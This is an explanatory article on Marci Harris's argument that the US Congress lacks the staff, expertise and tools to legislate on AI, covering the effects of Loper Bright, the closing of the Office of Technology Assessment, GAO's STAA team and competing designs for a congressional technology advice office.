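# Marci Harris on Congress's capacity to govern artificial intelligence

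## Who Marci Harris is and where Congress gets its technical advice

Marci Harris is an American lawyer and former congressional staffer who builds software for legislatures and advises them on technology. She argues that the US Congress lacks the staff, expert advice and internal tools to make good law on fast-moving technologies such as artificial intelligence. People who study the problem use the term "congressional capacity" for Congress's staff, expertise, money and tools.

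Harris began in local government, coordinating recovery from a 2003 tornado in Jackson, Tennessee, and holds law degrees from the University of Memphis and American University. From 2008 to 2010, according to Stanford Law School's *Marci Harris*, she worked for the health subcommittee of House Ways and Means, the committee that writes tax law. San Jose State University's *Marci Harris* describes her as counsel to the subcommittee's chairman and a member of the House team that drafted the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. According to Worth's *Marci Harris*, she worked on the law's transparency and anti-fraud measures, and the job left her frustrated at how few tools staff had for managing what came into their offices. She left Capitol Hill in February 2010 to build such a tool, which launched in January 2011, according to TEDxMidAtlantic.

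That tool was POPVOX, a website where people could tell lawmakers what they thought of a bill. The name now covers two organizations. POPVOX Inc. is a company that builds products for the public, lawmakers and their staff. It describes the current version of POPVOX as a service linking bills, members, hearings, witnesses and documents. POPVOX Foundation is a charity that Harris and colleagues started in 2021 to do research and train congressional staff. It relies on grants, including $300,000 over two years that Hewlett Foundation's *POPVOX Foundation* records for 2022. Aubrey Wilson, who directs government innovation there, calls the foundation nonpartisan and "vendor-neutral" in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026). That description applies only to the foundation. Harris also co-founded the company, which makes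 tools for legislatures, and that is relevant when the foundation advises legislatures to adopt more tools.

She is probably the foundation's current executive director. She signed a June 2025 letter with that title, and the company's undated *Team* page lists her as both executive director of the foundation and chief executive of POPVOX Inc. Harvard's Ash Center, where she is a policy fellow for the 2026–27 academic year, describes her as co-founder of the foundation and the company and lists no other title at either. Her forthcoming book, *Reconstitution*, is about governing in the AI era.

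### Who can help with a technology bill

A House member who wants a law that makes AI companies test their systems before release will ask her own staff first. The House has capped each member's office at 18 permanent employees since 1975, and since 1979 it has allowed up to four more in part-time or other limited roles. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) found that the average office has 15 people. Only about eight of them work in Washington, where they cover every subject the member votes on, plus the press and her calendar. They can answer within the hour, but they are unlikely to include a specialist in machine learning. Lifting the cap alone would probably change little, because the average office is already three people below it and offices seem to run out of money first.

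For anything deeper, the office can ask the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research arm inside the Library of Congress. Its analysts write reports and memos for members and committees, and they train staff. How much they help an office depends on what it thinks to ask. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, worked at CRS for ten years and answered thousands of requests. At the Committee on House Administration's July 2024 hearing, *Congress in a Post-Chevron World*, he said he could not recall any member asking him to explain a proposed regulation in his field. By his account, some of the shortage comes from not using people Congress already employs. CRS is also behind on its own work. Wilson reports that it has yet to summarize thousands of bills, after years of testing AI on the task.

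Lawyers in the House's Office of the Legislative Counsel then turn the member's idea into statutory language. They can make a definition of "AI system" precise enough for a court, but someone else has to judge whether it covers the right systems. Kosar doubted that the office would have the knowledge to do that, or could check an agency's figures for the costs and benefits of a rule. Laws can also be vague because of an incentive that neither drafters nor more experts can remove. Drawing on his own time as a congressional aide, Thallam (2024) said in *Testimony on Congress in a Post-Chevron World* that people find it easier to agree on a proposal when it is less defined.

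The bill now goes to a committee, where most of Congress's subject specialists work. Energy and Commerce, which handles much technology legislation along with health and energy, had 88 staff in 2023. Harris would put new money into committees. Asked in Roll Call's *More congressional staff?* (2024) about strengthening CRS or GAO, or creating a new office for regulation, she liked the ideas but said "it makes more sense to beef up committee expertise", because committee staff know the detail as well as the agencies do. Her view is unsurprising for a former committee counsel, though that doesn't make it wrong. She also expected private employers to compete for the same regulatory lawyers, offering salaries Congress would struggle to match.

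Committees can call outside experts as witnesses, but hearings convey only limited information. At the July 2024 hearing, each member had five minutes for questions, with follow-up in writing. Executive branch officials used to provide a lot of information at hearings, but *Government by Committee*, which draws partly on interviews with staff in both branches, finds that House committees now hear from fewer of them. Agency officials may not be the best people to ask about AI anyway. Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, said at the same July hearing that much AI expertise is outside the agencies.

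Much of the technical expertise Congress needs is in companies with a stake in the legislation. Their lobbyists can explain a system quickly, in detail and at no charge, but they choose which details to include. Advocates of a larger congressional budget, quoted on a Claremont McKenna College site, say Congress has come to rely on these lobbyists because it has too little expertise of its own. The claim is plausible, but it supported their request for more money, and they gave no measure of the reliance.

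The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, is a more independent source. It studies federal programs and spending at Congress's request, and has had a science and technology team since 2019. But a study takes far longer than a memo or a phone call, and a bill may have advanced or died before GAO finishes.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) comes in later still. Once a committee has approved a bill and sent it to the full House, the law requires CBO to estimate the bill's cost if it affects spending or revenue. CBO can tell members what the testing requirement would cost the government, but it will not tell them whether the tests would catch a dangerous system.

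Even good advice can still go unused after that. Kosar complained at the hearing that leaders bundle bills together and call members to the floor to vote by party, so committee work may not make it into the final text. If the law passes, an agency writes regulations under it, and somebody in Congress ought to read them. Kosar held up one proposed housing rule and estimated that an office without a specialist would need weeks to study it.

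### How large the apparatus is, and whether it is shrinking

Thallam, then at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the 2024 hearing that the House had 9,556 staff in 1984. That year, the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. He said the number of staff had fallen 3%, to 9,247, by the time the Court dropped that rule in 2024, but the second figure is Petersen's count for 2023.

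The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because 1984 was a high year. Petersen's totals are 9,176 for 1983 and 9,267 for 1985, so the House has gained 71 people since the year before *Chevron*. He also worked from telephone directories, and for years before 2020 he estimated members' staff from a sample of 45 offices, so a gap of 300 could easily be noise. The figures support the conclusion that House staffing has been roughly flat for forty years. Most of Thallam's point still stands, since he went on to ask whether anyone thought the work had become easier.

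The committee figures are firmer, since Petersen counted those staff in full.

| Year | Members' offices | Committees | Leadership | Officers and officials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 6,556 | 1,891 | 62 | 271 | 8,831 |
| 1984 | 7,050 | 1,974 | 65 | 444 | 9,556 |
| 1994 | 7,284 | 1,947 | 112 | 521 | 9,891 |
| 1995 | 6,502 | 1,258 | 125 | 818 | 8,724 |
| 2010 | 7,213 | 1,508 | 228 | 878 | 9,867 |
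| 2023 | 6,680 | 1,170 | 188 | 1,190 | 9,247 |

(Totals include a few dozen commission staff.)

House committees lost 40% of their staff between 1994 and 2023, and nearly all of the loss came in a single year. In 1995 a new Republican majority took over, and committee staff fell from 1,947 to 1,258. Congress defunded its Office of Technology Assessment that same year. Part of the fall in committee staff may be relabeling, because the count of "officers and officials", who run the House's central services, rose by 297 at the same time, and Petersen warns that reorganizations can shift similar work between categories. Still, committee staff never got back above 1,508. The long-run growth has gone to party leaders and central services, though central services include the lawyers who draft legislation, so some of that growth supports lawmaking. Roll Call reports that Senate committee staff grew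 by 10% between 1977 and 2022, from 1,084 to 1,194.

The clearest recent figures for the support agencies are their budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) puts fiscal 2026 funding at $136.1 million for CRS, $74.8 million for CBO and $811.9 million for GAO. The Capitol Police received $852.4 million, about six times as much as CRS. The Architect of the Capitol, who looks after the buildings, received $811.9 million, within $25,000 of GAO's funding.

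GAO is the agency under most pressure. In July 2025 a group of civic organizations wrote *Senate Leg Branch Approps Funding Letter FY 2026* (2025), asking senators to protect GAO's funding from a House Republican plan to halve it. Harris had signed a similar appeal in June, *Letter Opposing GAO Funding Cuts and Authority Limits* (2025), by Townsend, Brian and colleagues. The halving did not become law, but the threat of cuts led GAO to offer early retirement and buyouts to 300 employees, nearly a tenth of its workforce, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved another cut, of 24.6%, for fiscal 2027, after voting down an amendment to give GAO more.

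Harris prefers committees, but the same 2026 bill would cut $10 million, or 5.4%, from the budget for the staff and expenses of House committees other than Appropriations. It would also put $10 million into renovating committee hearing rooms and raise members' own office allowances by 5.9%.

POPVOX Foundation estimates that the legislative branch's budget is about 1/120, or 0.8%, of the executive branch's nondefense, non-mandatory funding, according to Roll Call's *A bigger, bolder Congress?* (2024). "Non-mandatory" funding excludes programs such as Social Security, which are funded without a yearly vote. An independent figure from the advocacy group Demand Progress, quoted in *The Underfunding of the First Branch*, is similar. The group compared just under $5 billion for the legislative branch in fiscal 2020 with $621.5 billion of nondefense discretionary spending. It gave the ratio as 0.7%,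 but the division gives 0.8%.

The ratio shows how small Congress is beside the agencies it oversees, but not whether its funding has declined relative to other spending. The advocates' case for that decline is weaker. Demand Progress compared 1995 with 2020 and found that legislative funding had lagged. But in the Congressional Research Service's series, which measures the legislative share of all discretionary spending including defense, 1995 is the highest year since 1976 and 2020 is the lowest. Over the whole period the share has stayed around 0.4%. A colleague of Harris's, writing on The Fulcrum's *congressional capacity* page, still found a lag using years less favorable to the argument. Legislative funding rose 50% from fiscal 2001 to fiscal 2022, while nondefense discretionary spending rose by more than 90%. The colleague added that most of the legislative increase went to buildings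 and police. So the lag behind nondefense spending does not depend on starting in 1995, even though Congress has roughly kept its share of discretionary spending as a whole.

### The two reform bodies of 2019

Harris developed much of her argument for two groups that took up these problems in 2019. She testified before one of them, the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, a temporary committee that sat until 2022. It made more than 200 recommendations, according to the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Notice & Comment, and a subcommittee of House Administration then took over its work. Roll Call credits that work with raising staff pay, but as of July 2024 the staff had not grown.

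The other was an American Political Science Association (APSA) task force on how to reform Congress. Harris served on its technology and innovation group and helped write its technology recommendations. The Council of Europe's *World Forum for Democracy 2019* lists her role in the group among her positions that year.

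## Harris's argument that Congress falls behind in three ways

In 2019, while working on the political science task force, Harris published an essay setting out her core argument. It starts from the "pacing problem", the growing gap between the speed of science and technology and the speed of the law and ethical oversight that govern them. Harris first credited the term to the bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who pointed her to Gary Marchant, a professor at Arizona State University. Marchant said that he and his colleagues had coined it for a grant in the mid-2000s.

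Harris added the idea that Congress has three of these gaps. She developed it with two political scientists on the task force, Claire Abernathy of Stockton University and Kevin Esterling of the University of California, Riverside. In *Congress, Technology, and Innovation*, the three then told the Select Committee that Congress lacked the expertise to find good policies for new technologies and had failed to adopt tools that would help its own work.

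### The three pacing problems

The external pacing problem is that industry and society adopt new technologies faster than Congress can understand them. Harris's examples include encryption, cryptocurrency, self-driving cars and AI. She says Congress has too few staff and advisers to see such changes coming, so a law can be out of date by the time it takes effect. Most of the essay's evidence for this concerns Congress's reputation, such as the hearings where members showed how little they knew about Facebook.

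A 2023 report by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, has firmer examples. In 2009 Congress passed a $30 billion law to digitize medical records, but did not address how hospitals would transfer records to each other. Between 2005 and 2011 Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of border sensors and cameras that did not work properly. Signs of trouble had appeared by 2007, but apparently nobody raised them in oversight, and Congress seems to have relied on assurances from Boeing, which was building the fence.

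The inter-branch problem is that Congress has fallen behind the agencies it oversees. From 2014 the executive branch recruited technologists through programs such as the US Digital Service and a government software team called 18F, while Congress neglected its own technology. Harris finds this ironic because Congress ordered much of the executive branch's modernization. She names five laws signed between 2014 and 2019, including one that told agencies to put their forms online. Some of her examples are now out of date, because in 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F and turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service. Those changes may have narrowed the gap, but they did not add to Congress's own expertise.

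Congress's internal problem is its old tools. In 2019 Harris described staff logging constituents' calls by hand, members cosponsoring bills on paper, and Capitol security that depended on police officers recognizing lawmakers' faces. Thallam gave the Committee on House Administration a later example at its July 2024 hearing. Agencies must send Congress a report on every new rule, and in 2020 they still had to file these reports on paper, which the pandemic made difficult. When he asked whether they could file electronically and send the paper later, he was told, "We do not have the capacity to set up such a system."

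Harris argues that the three problems make one another worse. An aide who spends hours struggling with obsolete software has little time to learn about a new technology, so bad internal tools widen the external gap. They also weaken oversight, because annual reports and audits are poorly suited to tracking agencies that increasingly run on real-time data and algorithms. The staff-time argument is plausible, but Harris does not measure the hours lost, and an office that recovered some of them could easily use them for constituent mail instead of learning about technology.

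### What changed when *Chevron* fell

Five years after the essay, the Supreme Court made vague laws riskier for Congress. Until then, courts had used the two-step test from the 1984 *Chevron* decision, which the Georgetown law professor Josh Chafetz described at the same hearing. A court first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the disputed point. If it had, everyone had to follow the law as written. If the law was silent or ambiguous, the court deferred to the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if the judges preferred another.

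The Court ended that deference in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts "must exercise their independent judgment" on whether an agency has stayed within its authority. Under an older, weaker rule called *Skidmore*, judges can still give some weight to an agency's view because of its expertise. The decision is also narrower than some reactions suggested. In Senate testimony, Squitieri pointed out that agencies find facts, make policy choices and interpret the law, and that *Loper Bright* deals only with how courts review legal interpretations.

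Harris submitted written testimony to the July 2024 hearing and returned to the subject a year later in *A year after Loper Bright, Congress has failed to step up* (The Hill, 2025). She quoted Justice Elena Kagan, who said during oral argument that future AI laws would have gaps because "Congress can hardly see a week into the future." *Chevron*'s defenders saw this as a reason to let agencies fill the gaps. Harris thought the doubts about Congress had proved well founded, but she wanted Congress to fix the weakness. She argued that lawmakers must write clearer laws if they want regulations to survive in court, which would require better-funded support agencies, more staff with legal and scientific knowledge, and modern tools.

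Harris's claim that *Loper Bright* "shifted responsibility" to Congress is a little strong. Congress could always write clear laws, and under *Chevron* a clear law already bound the agency. The decision mainly gave judges, rather than agencies, the last word on what an unclear law means. Harris recognizes this when she warns that if Congress doesn't decide, the courts will.

Clear drafting may not be enough either. Chafetz told the committee that under another recent rule, the "major questions" doctrine, the Supreme Court can reject the most natural reading of a law if it considers the agency's action important enough. Hiring more technical staff would not prevent this.

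### An undefined term in an AI law

Suppose Congress requires developers to test any "highly capable AI model" before release and puts the Commerce Department in charge, but doesn't define the phrase. The department issues a rule that counts a model as highly capable if its developer used more than a certain amount of computing power to train it. One company has a model that is over the limit but only forecasts the weather. The company sues, arguing that "capable" refers to what a model can do.

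Before *Loper Bright*, the court would have found no definition in the law and asked whether computing power was a reasonable way to interpret the phrase. The department would probably have won. If it had later switched to a definition based on test scores, the court could have deferred to that too.

Today the judge would decide what "highly capable" means, and the department's view would be one argument among several. The company could win even if the department's interpretation was reasonable. The department would also find it harder to defend changing the definition later. Chafetz said that agencies must now keep their interpretations consistent to get even *Skidmore* respect, and he thought it made no sense to hold them to their first attempts on AI. Courts also weigh other factors, so agencies are less bound by their early interpretations than he implied, but his worry makes sense for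 a technology that changes this quickly.

Broadband is a real case with some of the same features. Under *Chevron*, courts at different times upheld opposite classifications of internet service by the Federal Communications Commission. After *Loper Bright*, a court used the new standard to strike down the commission's net neutrality rules, which depended on one of those classifications. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Celebrating the One Year Anniversary of a Landmark Supreme Court Victory* lists that ruling among the main effects of *Loper Bright*.

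To write its own definition of "highly capable," Congress would need to know how well computing power predicts dangerous abilities and how much a developer can improve a model after training it. It would have to decide whether a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its developer. It would also need some idea of how soon any number in the law would go out of date.

Congress can more easily write "as defined by the Secretary of Commerce" into the law. A witness told a senator, in a hearing recording on Dailymotion, that laws commonly do this and that it lets an official make something like "a small law". Thallam stressed in his written testimony to the Committee on House Administration that *Loper Bright* does not limit what Congress may delegate. Congress can also draw on agencies' knowledge before a bill passes. Schwartz (2025), testifying for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a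 think tank, urged lawmakers to work with regulators during the legislative process.

Express delegation is probably the best answer to Harris's claim that Congress must now write much more precise laws. Members would still need expertise to choose the right agency, set limits on its power and notice if it picks a bad definition. Congress may also not always be able to delegate this way. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Supreme Court Opens the Door* (2024) treats whether the Court will narrow what Congress can delegate as an open question.

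### The cuts of 2025

Harris's most serious charge in 2025 was that Congress was "actively dismantling its own capacity". House appropriators had just proposed cutting funding for GAO by 50% and for the Library of Congress, which includes CRS, by 10%. She said the cuts would eliminate more than 1,000 expert positions.

Her percentages were right. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) puts the proposed cuts at 48.8% for GAO and 9.9% for the Library. But the same bill would have raised CRS's budget by 3.7% and given the House lawyers who draft legislation 28% more. Those two offices are among the most directly useful for writing clearer laws. The bill severely threatened GAO but was much less of a threat to the rest of the expertise Harris was worried about.

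Neither cut became law. The funding act that President Trump signed on November 12, 2025, after a six-week shutdown, kept both budgets at the previous year's level.

| Fiscal 2026 budget | Previous year | House bill | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | $811.9 million | $415.4 million | $811.9 million |
| Library of Congress, including CRS | $852.2 million | $767.6 million | $852.2 million |
| CRS alone | $136.1 million | $141.1 million | $136.1 million |
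| House Office of the Legislative Counsel | $14.7 million | $18.7 million | $18.7 million |

Funding rose 17.6% for Senate committees other than Appropriations and 2.3% for their House counterparts. A frozen budget buys less each year, and the threat of cuts alone led GAO to offer buyouts. Still, "dismantling" is a better description of what one House committee wanted than of what Congress did.

Harris also wrote that Congress had taken "no meaningful steps" to review or update the laws that *Loper Bright* exposed to challenge. A few senators were working on the problem. Schmitt (2025) offered bill proposals and a guide to drafting delegations of power in *The Post-Chevron Working Group Report*. The following month, Lankford (2025) opened a Senate hearing on how Congress should adapt. Harris's complaint mostly holds, because neither the report nor the hearing changed a law.

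### Whether the shortage is of knowledge or of will

Advocates of more expertise often cite a 2016 survey of senior congressional staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional offices. *State of the Congress* (Goldschmidt, 2017) reported that 81% thought access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise inside the legislative branch was very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with it. About 130 people answered those questions, which covered policy in general, not technology in particular.

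The 24% figure alone makes staff access look worse than it was. Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem* reports that staff who were at least somewhat satisfied with their access outnumbered the dissatisfied by 49 percentage points. On Congress's technology, the dissatisfied outnumbered the satisfied by 23 points. The survey is therefore better evidence for Harris's internal pacing problem than for a shortage of experts. Only 6% were very satisfied with the time and resources members had to consider policy, which fits her point about time, but the survey can't show that old software was the cause.

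According to The Fulcrum, the share of staff who were very satisfied with their access to expertise later rose, from 12% in 2022 to 32% in 2023. In *State of the Congress 2024*, Goldschmidt (2024) thought the Select Committee's work was the likely reason. That may be right, but only 138 of roughly 2,700 invited staff took part in the 2023 survey. The 2016 figure was also twice the 2022 figure, so 2022 may have been an unusually low year.

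A more basic objection is that Congress knows enough to act but doesn't want to. Goldschmidt's 2017 report argued against that view, suggesting that Congress may work badly because it lacks the capacity to work well. Her 2023 respondents gave the objection some support. Eighty percent of the Democrats among them and 43% of the Republicans strongly agreed that polarization had recently blocked otherwise uncontroversial ideas. One House chief of staff doubted that everyone in Congress wanted it to function well.

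Kriner (2026), a political scientist at Cornell, writes that Congress barely resisted when Trump withheld money it had appropriated and imposed tariffs on his own authority. Kriner considers these clear violations of the law, and most of the public opposed them. Members of Congress could see what was happening without technical advice. Kriner points to partisan incentives to explain their weak response.

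The attack on GAO looks similar. Democrats called it political retribution for GAO's finding that Trump illegally withheld funds, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025). The House bill would also have barred GAO from suing over withheld money unless Congress first voted to allow it. When House appropriators approved another GAO cut in May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026) noted that the White House had targeted the agency over the same investigations. This doesn't prove the motive, but it makes the Democrats' account believable. If they are right, Congress nearly lost expertise because some of its members disliked what the experts had found.

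Harris's own writing is consistent with this. Her 2019 essay cites the policy researcher Adam Thierer, who lists political inertia among the reasons the pacing problem is getting worse. She ends her 2025 article with a question about Congress's will, asking whether it "will invest" in the people and tools it needs.

The best reply on her behalf is that Congress also makes mistakes when it wants to act. It had the will and the money to digitize medical records and build the border fence, but got both wrong. The Brennan Center cites a study that found bills using research language were 82% more likely to become law. This is weaker support, because lawmakers who cite research may be better at passing bills anyway. On the whole, a lack of knowledge better explains why Congress passes bad laws than why it fails to pass laws at all.

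Crews had a different objection. He said much AI expertise is outside the agencies, and he warned the July 2024 hearing that the same doubt would apply to a new congressional office for analyzing regulations. He added that lawmakers should be slow to regulate because suppliers, customers and the media already discipline companies that misbehave.

He is surely right about where much of the expertise is, but the border fence shows what can happen when Congress takes a company's word. The Brennan Center cites research in which even the most ideological staff trusted the support agencies twice as much as outside groups that shared their politics. That is a reason to have people inside Congress who can judge what outsiders tell it. Harris, Abernathy and Esterling also wanted Congress to consult a wider range of outsiders. Crews may hold a similar view on staffing, since his written testimony to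 the Committee on House Administration called for "appropriate resources and full-time personnel" so that Congress could take back rule-writing from regulatory agencies.

Others think Congress should first make better use of the resources it has. Americans for Prosperity's *Building Up Congress* (2025) accepts that Congress may need more resources, but argues that it could do a lot by returning work to its committees. Harris would welcome that, though House committees would take on the work with far fewer staff than they once had.

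Congress has legislated on at least one harm from AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Congress defined the key term itself, and the test is whether a reasonable person would take the fake for a real image. A jury can apply that test by looking at the image, but a law on the most advanced systems would need to define a term like "highly capable", which a jury could not judge by looking.

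For those systems, the White House turned to a voluntary accord in September 2026. A voluntary commitment has no statutory wording for an agency or a judge to interpret, so the dispute over *Chevron* has little bearing on it. The accord suggests that Congress had not already made the same commitments mandatory, which fits Harris's view that Congress is falling behind. But both of her articles came out before the accord, so the comparison is not hers. The accord is also weak evidence for her explanation, because Congress could just as easily have failed to act for lack of agreement as for lack of expertise.

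## Proposals for a technology advice office and the Future Congress coalition

Congress once had an office for questions like what "highly capable" should mean in an AI law. A 1972 law created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied the likely benefits and harms of new technologies and set out what Congress could do about them. OTA lost its funding in 1995, and most plans for better technical advice would either restart it or give its work to someone else.

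### How OTA worked

A board of twelve members of Congress governed OTA, with six from each chamber and equal numbers from each party. The board's chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* explains that, under the law, a study could start only at the request of a committee chair, the board, or OTA's director after consulting the board. Committee chairs could also forward requests from their committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. A House member who wanted help with her own AI bill would have had to persuade one of these people first.

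OTA's staff relied heavily on contractors and advisory panels to help decide what each study should cover, and on outside experts to review the draft. This let a small office study subjects from medicine to missile defense without keeping specialists in every field. Its reports gave policy options but didn't recommend one. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon professor and former House committee aide, contrasted this with the National Academies, the private scientific bodies that also advise the government. Their panels generally try to agree on what Congress should do, and he thought many members of Congress would rather see the pros and cons and decide for themselves.

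Duffany (2025) writes in *Bring back the OTA* that OTA reports usually ran to between 100 and 300 pages. OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers, memos and workshop proceedings. In its last full year, it could employ up to 143 staff and had $21.3 million in funding, or about $33.4 million in 2019 prices.

### Why Congress closed it

The main argument for closing OTA in 1995 was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, the Republican who ran the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, said OTA had done a good job but that CRS and GAO could do the same work. Republican senator Charles Grassley, who sat on OTA's board, disagreed. He said that 58% of OTA's staff had doctorates, mostly in relevant fields, compared with 4% at GAO, and that GAO relied on OTA for the technical parts of its own studies. Later events support Grassley, since by 2002 Congress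 was paying GAO to try out technology assessment, which would have been unnecessary if GAO had already been doing it.

The complaint about speed was better founded. A full study could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, said in 2001 that too many reports came out well after Congress had decided. OTA's defenders pointed out that it also gave briefings, testimony and shorter papers. Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, said in 2006 that many of its reports were still useful. Their usefulness ten years later is a sign of quality, but they may still have come out too late to inform a vote.

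Some Republicans also thought OTA was biased, largely because of its work on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls but accused part of its staff of trying to discredit the shield. Experts at the missile defense program and at Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the technical accuracy of OTA's study. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director commended it, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defense. Holt responded that OTA had said the technology wouldn't work as claimed because that was what it found.

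OTA's evenly split board didn't remove the suspicion. Democrats had dominated Congress for most of the office's existence, and critics said it mainly served the few members on its board. A new office assessing AI would probably face the same problem, since a finding that a popular technology is dangerous, or that a feared one is safe, will displease someone in power.

Cost was a weak reason to close OTA, which took less than 1% of Congress's budget. A House proposal would have moved a smaller OTA into CRS for $15 million a year, but Senate appropriators objected that the merger would harm CRS, and the proposal failed. M. Granger Morgan, a former OTA staff member, wrote just after the closure that the office "got lost in the dust of the political stampede" to shrink Congress. That seems a fair account of how an office with Republican defenders closed, though the anger over missile defense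 had left it with fewer.

### What GAO does now

GAO published its first assessment, on the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, in 2002 and had completed 16 by April 2020. In 2019, at Congress's urging, it set up a larger team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA). GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team had 49 people in 2019 and expected to have 175 in 2025.

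STAA is about as big as OTA was. GAO's staff costs in fiscal 2025 were about $215,000 per employee, so 175 people would cost roughly $38 million a year, close to OTA's final budget adjusted for inflation. The two staffs differ more in their training. STAA's staff held 42 doctorates, so at most about a quarter of them had one, well below the share Grassley gave for OTA.

The team also works faster than OTA did, at least on its smaller products. It can answer some questions within 24 hours and produces two-page explainers in three months. By February 2025 it had published 53 of these explainers and 32 full assessments. In April 2026 GAO's acting head listed 44 assessments since 2019, including unfinished ones (Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). Eight have AI in the title, and three of those cover how developers build and train generative AI, its commercial development, and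 its effects on people and the environment. An aide trying to define "highly capable" would find some of the background there but would still have to write the definition.

Ordinary members have had a harder time getting STAA's attention. *Building a 21st Century Congress* (Miesen and Manley, 2021) found that GAO gave requests from individual members the lowest priority and had left them unanswered for years. GAO now says it has responded to every congressional request on science and technology, and it assigns senior officials as "ambassadors" to members who don't lead a committee or subcommittee. This is probably an improvement, though a response can be a phone call and GAO still puts some requests ahead of others.

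STAA's larger weakness is that its budget depends on GAO's. When House appropriators proposed halving GAO's funding in 2025, Gene Dodaro, then GAO's head, warned that he would have to stop all technical assistance and cut back on science and technology. The proposal failed, but GAO is still shrinking. Even with the budget increase it requested for fiscal 2027, it would have 10.2% fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024. Brown did not say how many of the lost jobs were in STAA. If members cut GAO's budget to punish it for its findings about the president's spending, they can also lose STAA's advice on AI.

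### The 2019 review

In 2018 Congress ordered an outside review of its scientific advice, including whether it needed a separate body to provide it. The National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a nonprofit that advises on how government runs, reported in October 2019. It found gaps in four of the six kinds of support it examined. One gap was in "horizon scanning", or looking for technologies that might matter to Congress years from now.

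NAPA also thought Congress lacked "absorptive capacity", the ability to understand and use the advice it already gets. It pointed to the loss of committee staff and to a steep drop in hearings, which help staff learn a subject. This is close to Harris's reasoning.

The review recommended a larger role for STAA, more quick-turnaround work from CRS, and a small new office led by a congressional science and technology advisor. The advisor would help committees hire experts and would lead a council to stop the agencies repeating one another's work.

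NAPA did not evaluate bringing back OTA because Congress had spent years building up the same function at GAO. Michael McCord, a member of the review panel, later said a revival wouldn't be a terrible idea, but he doubted it would last because Congress had declined to do it for 25 years. His doubt is reasonable, but it left much of Congress's question unanswered. Lincoln Network, a technology policy group, and Demand Progress also criticized the advisor plan. They said it didn't explain how the new office would choose topics or who would oversee it, and they wondered whether GAO's auditors could adapt to work involving forecasts and ethical questions.

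### The competing designs

In the Ash Center's 2020 paper *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, Zach Graves of Lincoln Network and Daniel Schuman of Demand Progress set out three approaches: strengthen STAA, restart OTA in an updated form, or combine the two. They wanted any new office to work faster than OTA had, be open to ordinary members and have a stronger director. They also wanted it to cover ethics and pay more attention to economics and market-based solutions, which might have answered some conservative complaints about OTA.

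Restarting OTA is legally simple. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could provide money, appoint a board and let the board hire a director. Congress did something similar with the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how agencies work. The conference also lost its funding in 1995, and Congress revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million. But restarting OTA under the old law would also bring back its limits on who can ask for a study. Changing them would require a new law, which would take longer and give opponents another chance to stop it.

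Two other designs come from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created. In July 2026 the commission published draft bills and began looking for sponsors. Its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would write STAA into law for ten years with $13.4 million a year. That would cover only about a third of the estimated cost of a 175-person team, so GAO would still have to find the rest. GAO's head would also continue to run the team, so STAA would have a firmer legal footing but little independence.

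The commission's other draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, would create the advisor that NAPA recommended. Leaders of the House and Senate would choose the advisor from six candidates, three from CRS and three from STAA. The office would answer members' requests, lend staff to committees and hold monthly briefings to which technology industry leaders would contribute. Those briefings could give companies another official way to reach the people writing laws about them, so the advisor would need to invite their critics too. In the draft, a clause meant to set a 90-day deadline for appointing the first advisor mistakenly refers to the paragraph on removing one.

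| Design | What it would supply | Speed | Who could ask | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA under the 1972 law | Long studies with policy options | Often 18 months or more in the past | Committee chairs, the board or the director | $6 million requested to restart |
| STAA written into law | Assessments, short explainers and consultations | From 24 hours to many months | Committees and members, with some requests taking priority | $13.4 million in the draft |
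| Science and technology advisor | Briefings, assessments and help with hiring | Monthly briefings, no deadline for requests | Any committee or member | No amount in the draft |

Harvard's Belfer Center proposed a looser alternative, a Congressional Futures Office that would work inside Congress, draw on outside networks of experts and add services gradually. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that keeps OTA's archive, has published a proposal for a science and technology hub. Either could suit a fast-moving subject like AI, but a new body would have to earn members' trust.

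When Duffany interviewed him in 2025, Schuman still wanted an independent office with its own budget line, though he found it hard to imagine Congress creating one at the time. A separate budget would protect the office from attacks on GAO but also make it easy to abolish, as OTA's history shows. STAA has probably been safer inside GAO, a large agency with many other defenders, at least until GAO became a target.

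Enlarging STAA looks like the best near-term option for an AI bill. It already has the staff and can answer quickly, while a new OTA would spend its first year or two finding a director and an office. The case for OTA is stronger in the longer term, because members of both parties would share responsibility for it. Miesen and Manley suggested getting some of that benefit sooner by giving STAA a governing body that includes members of Congress.

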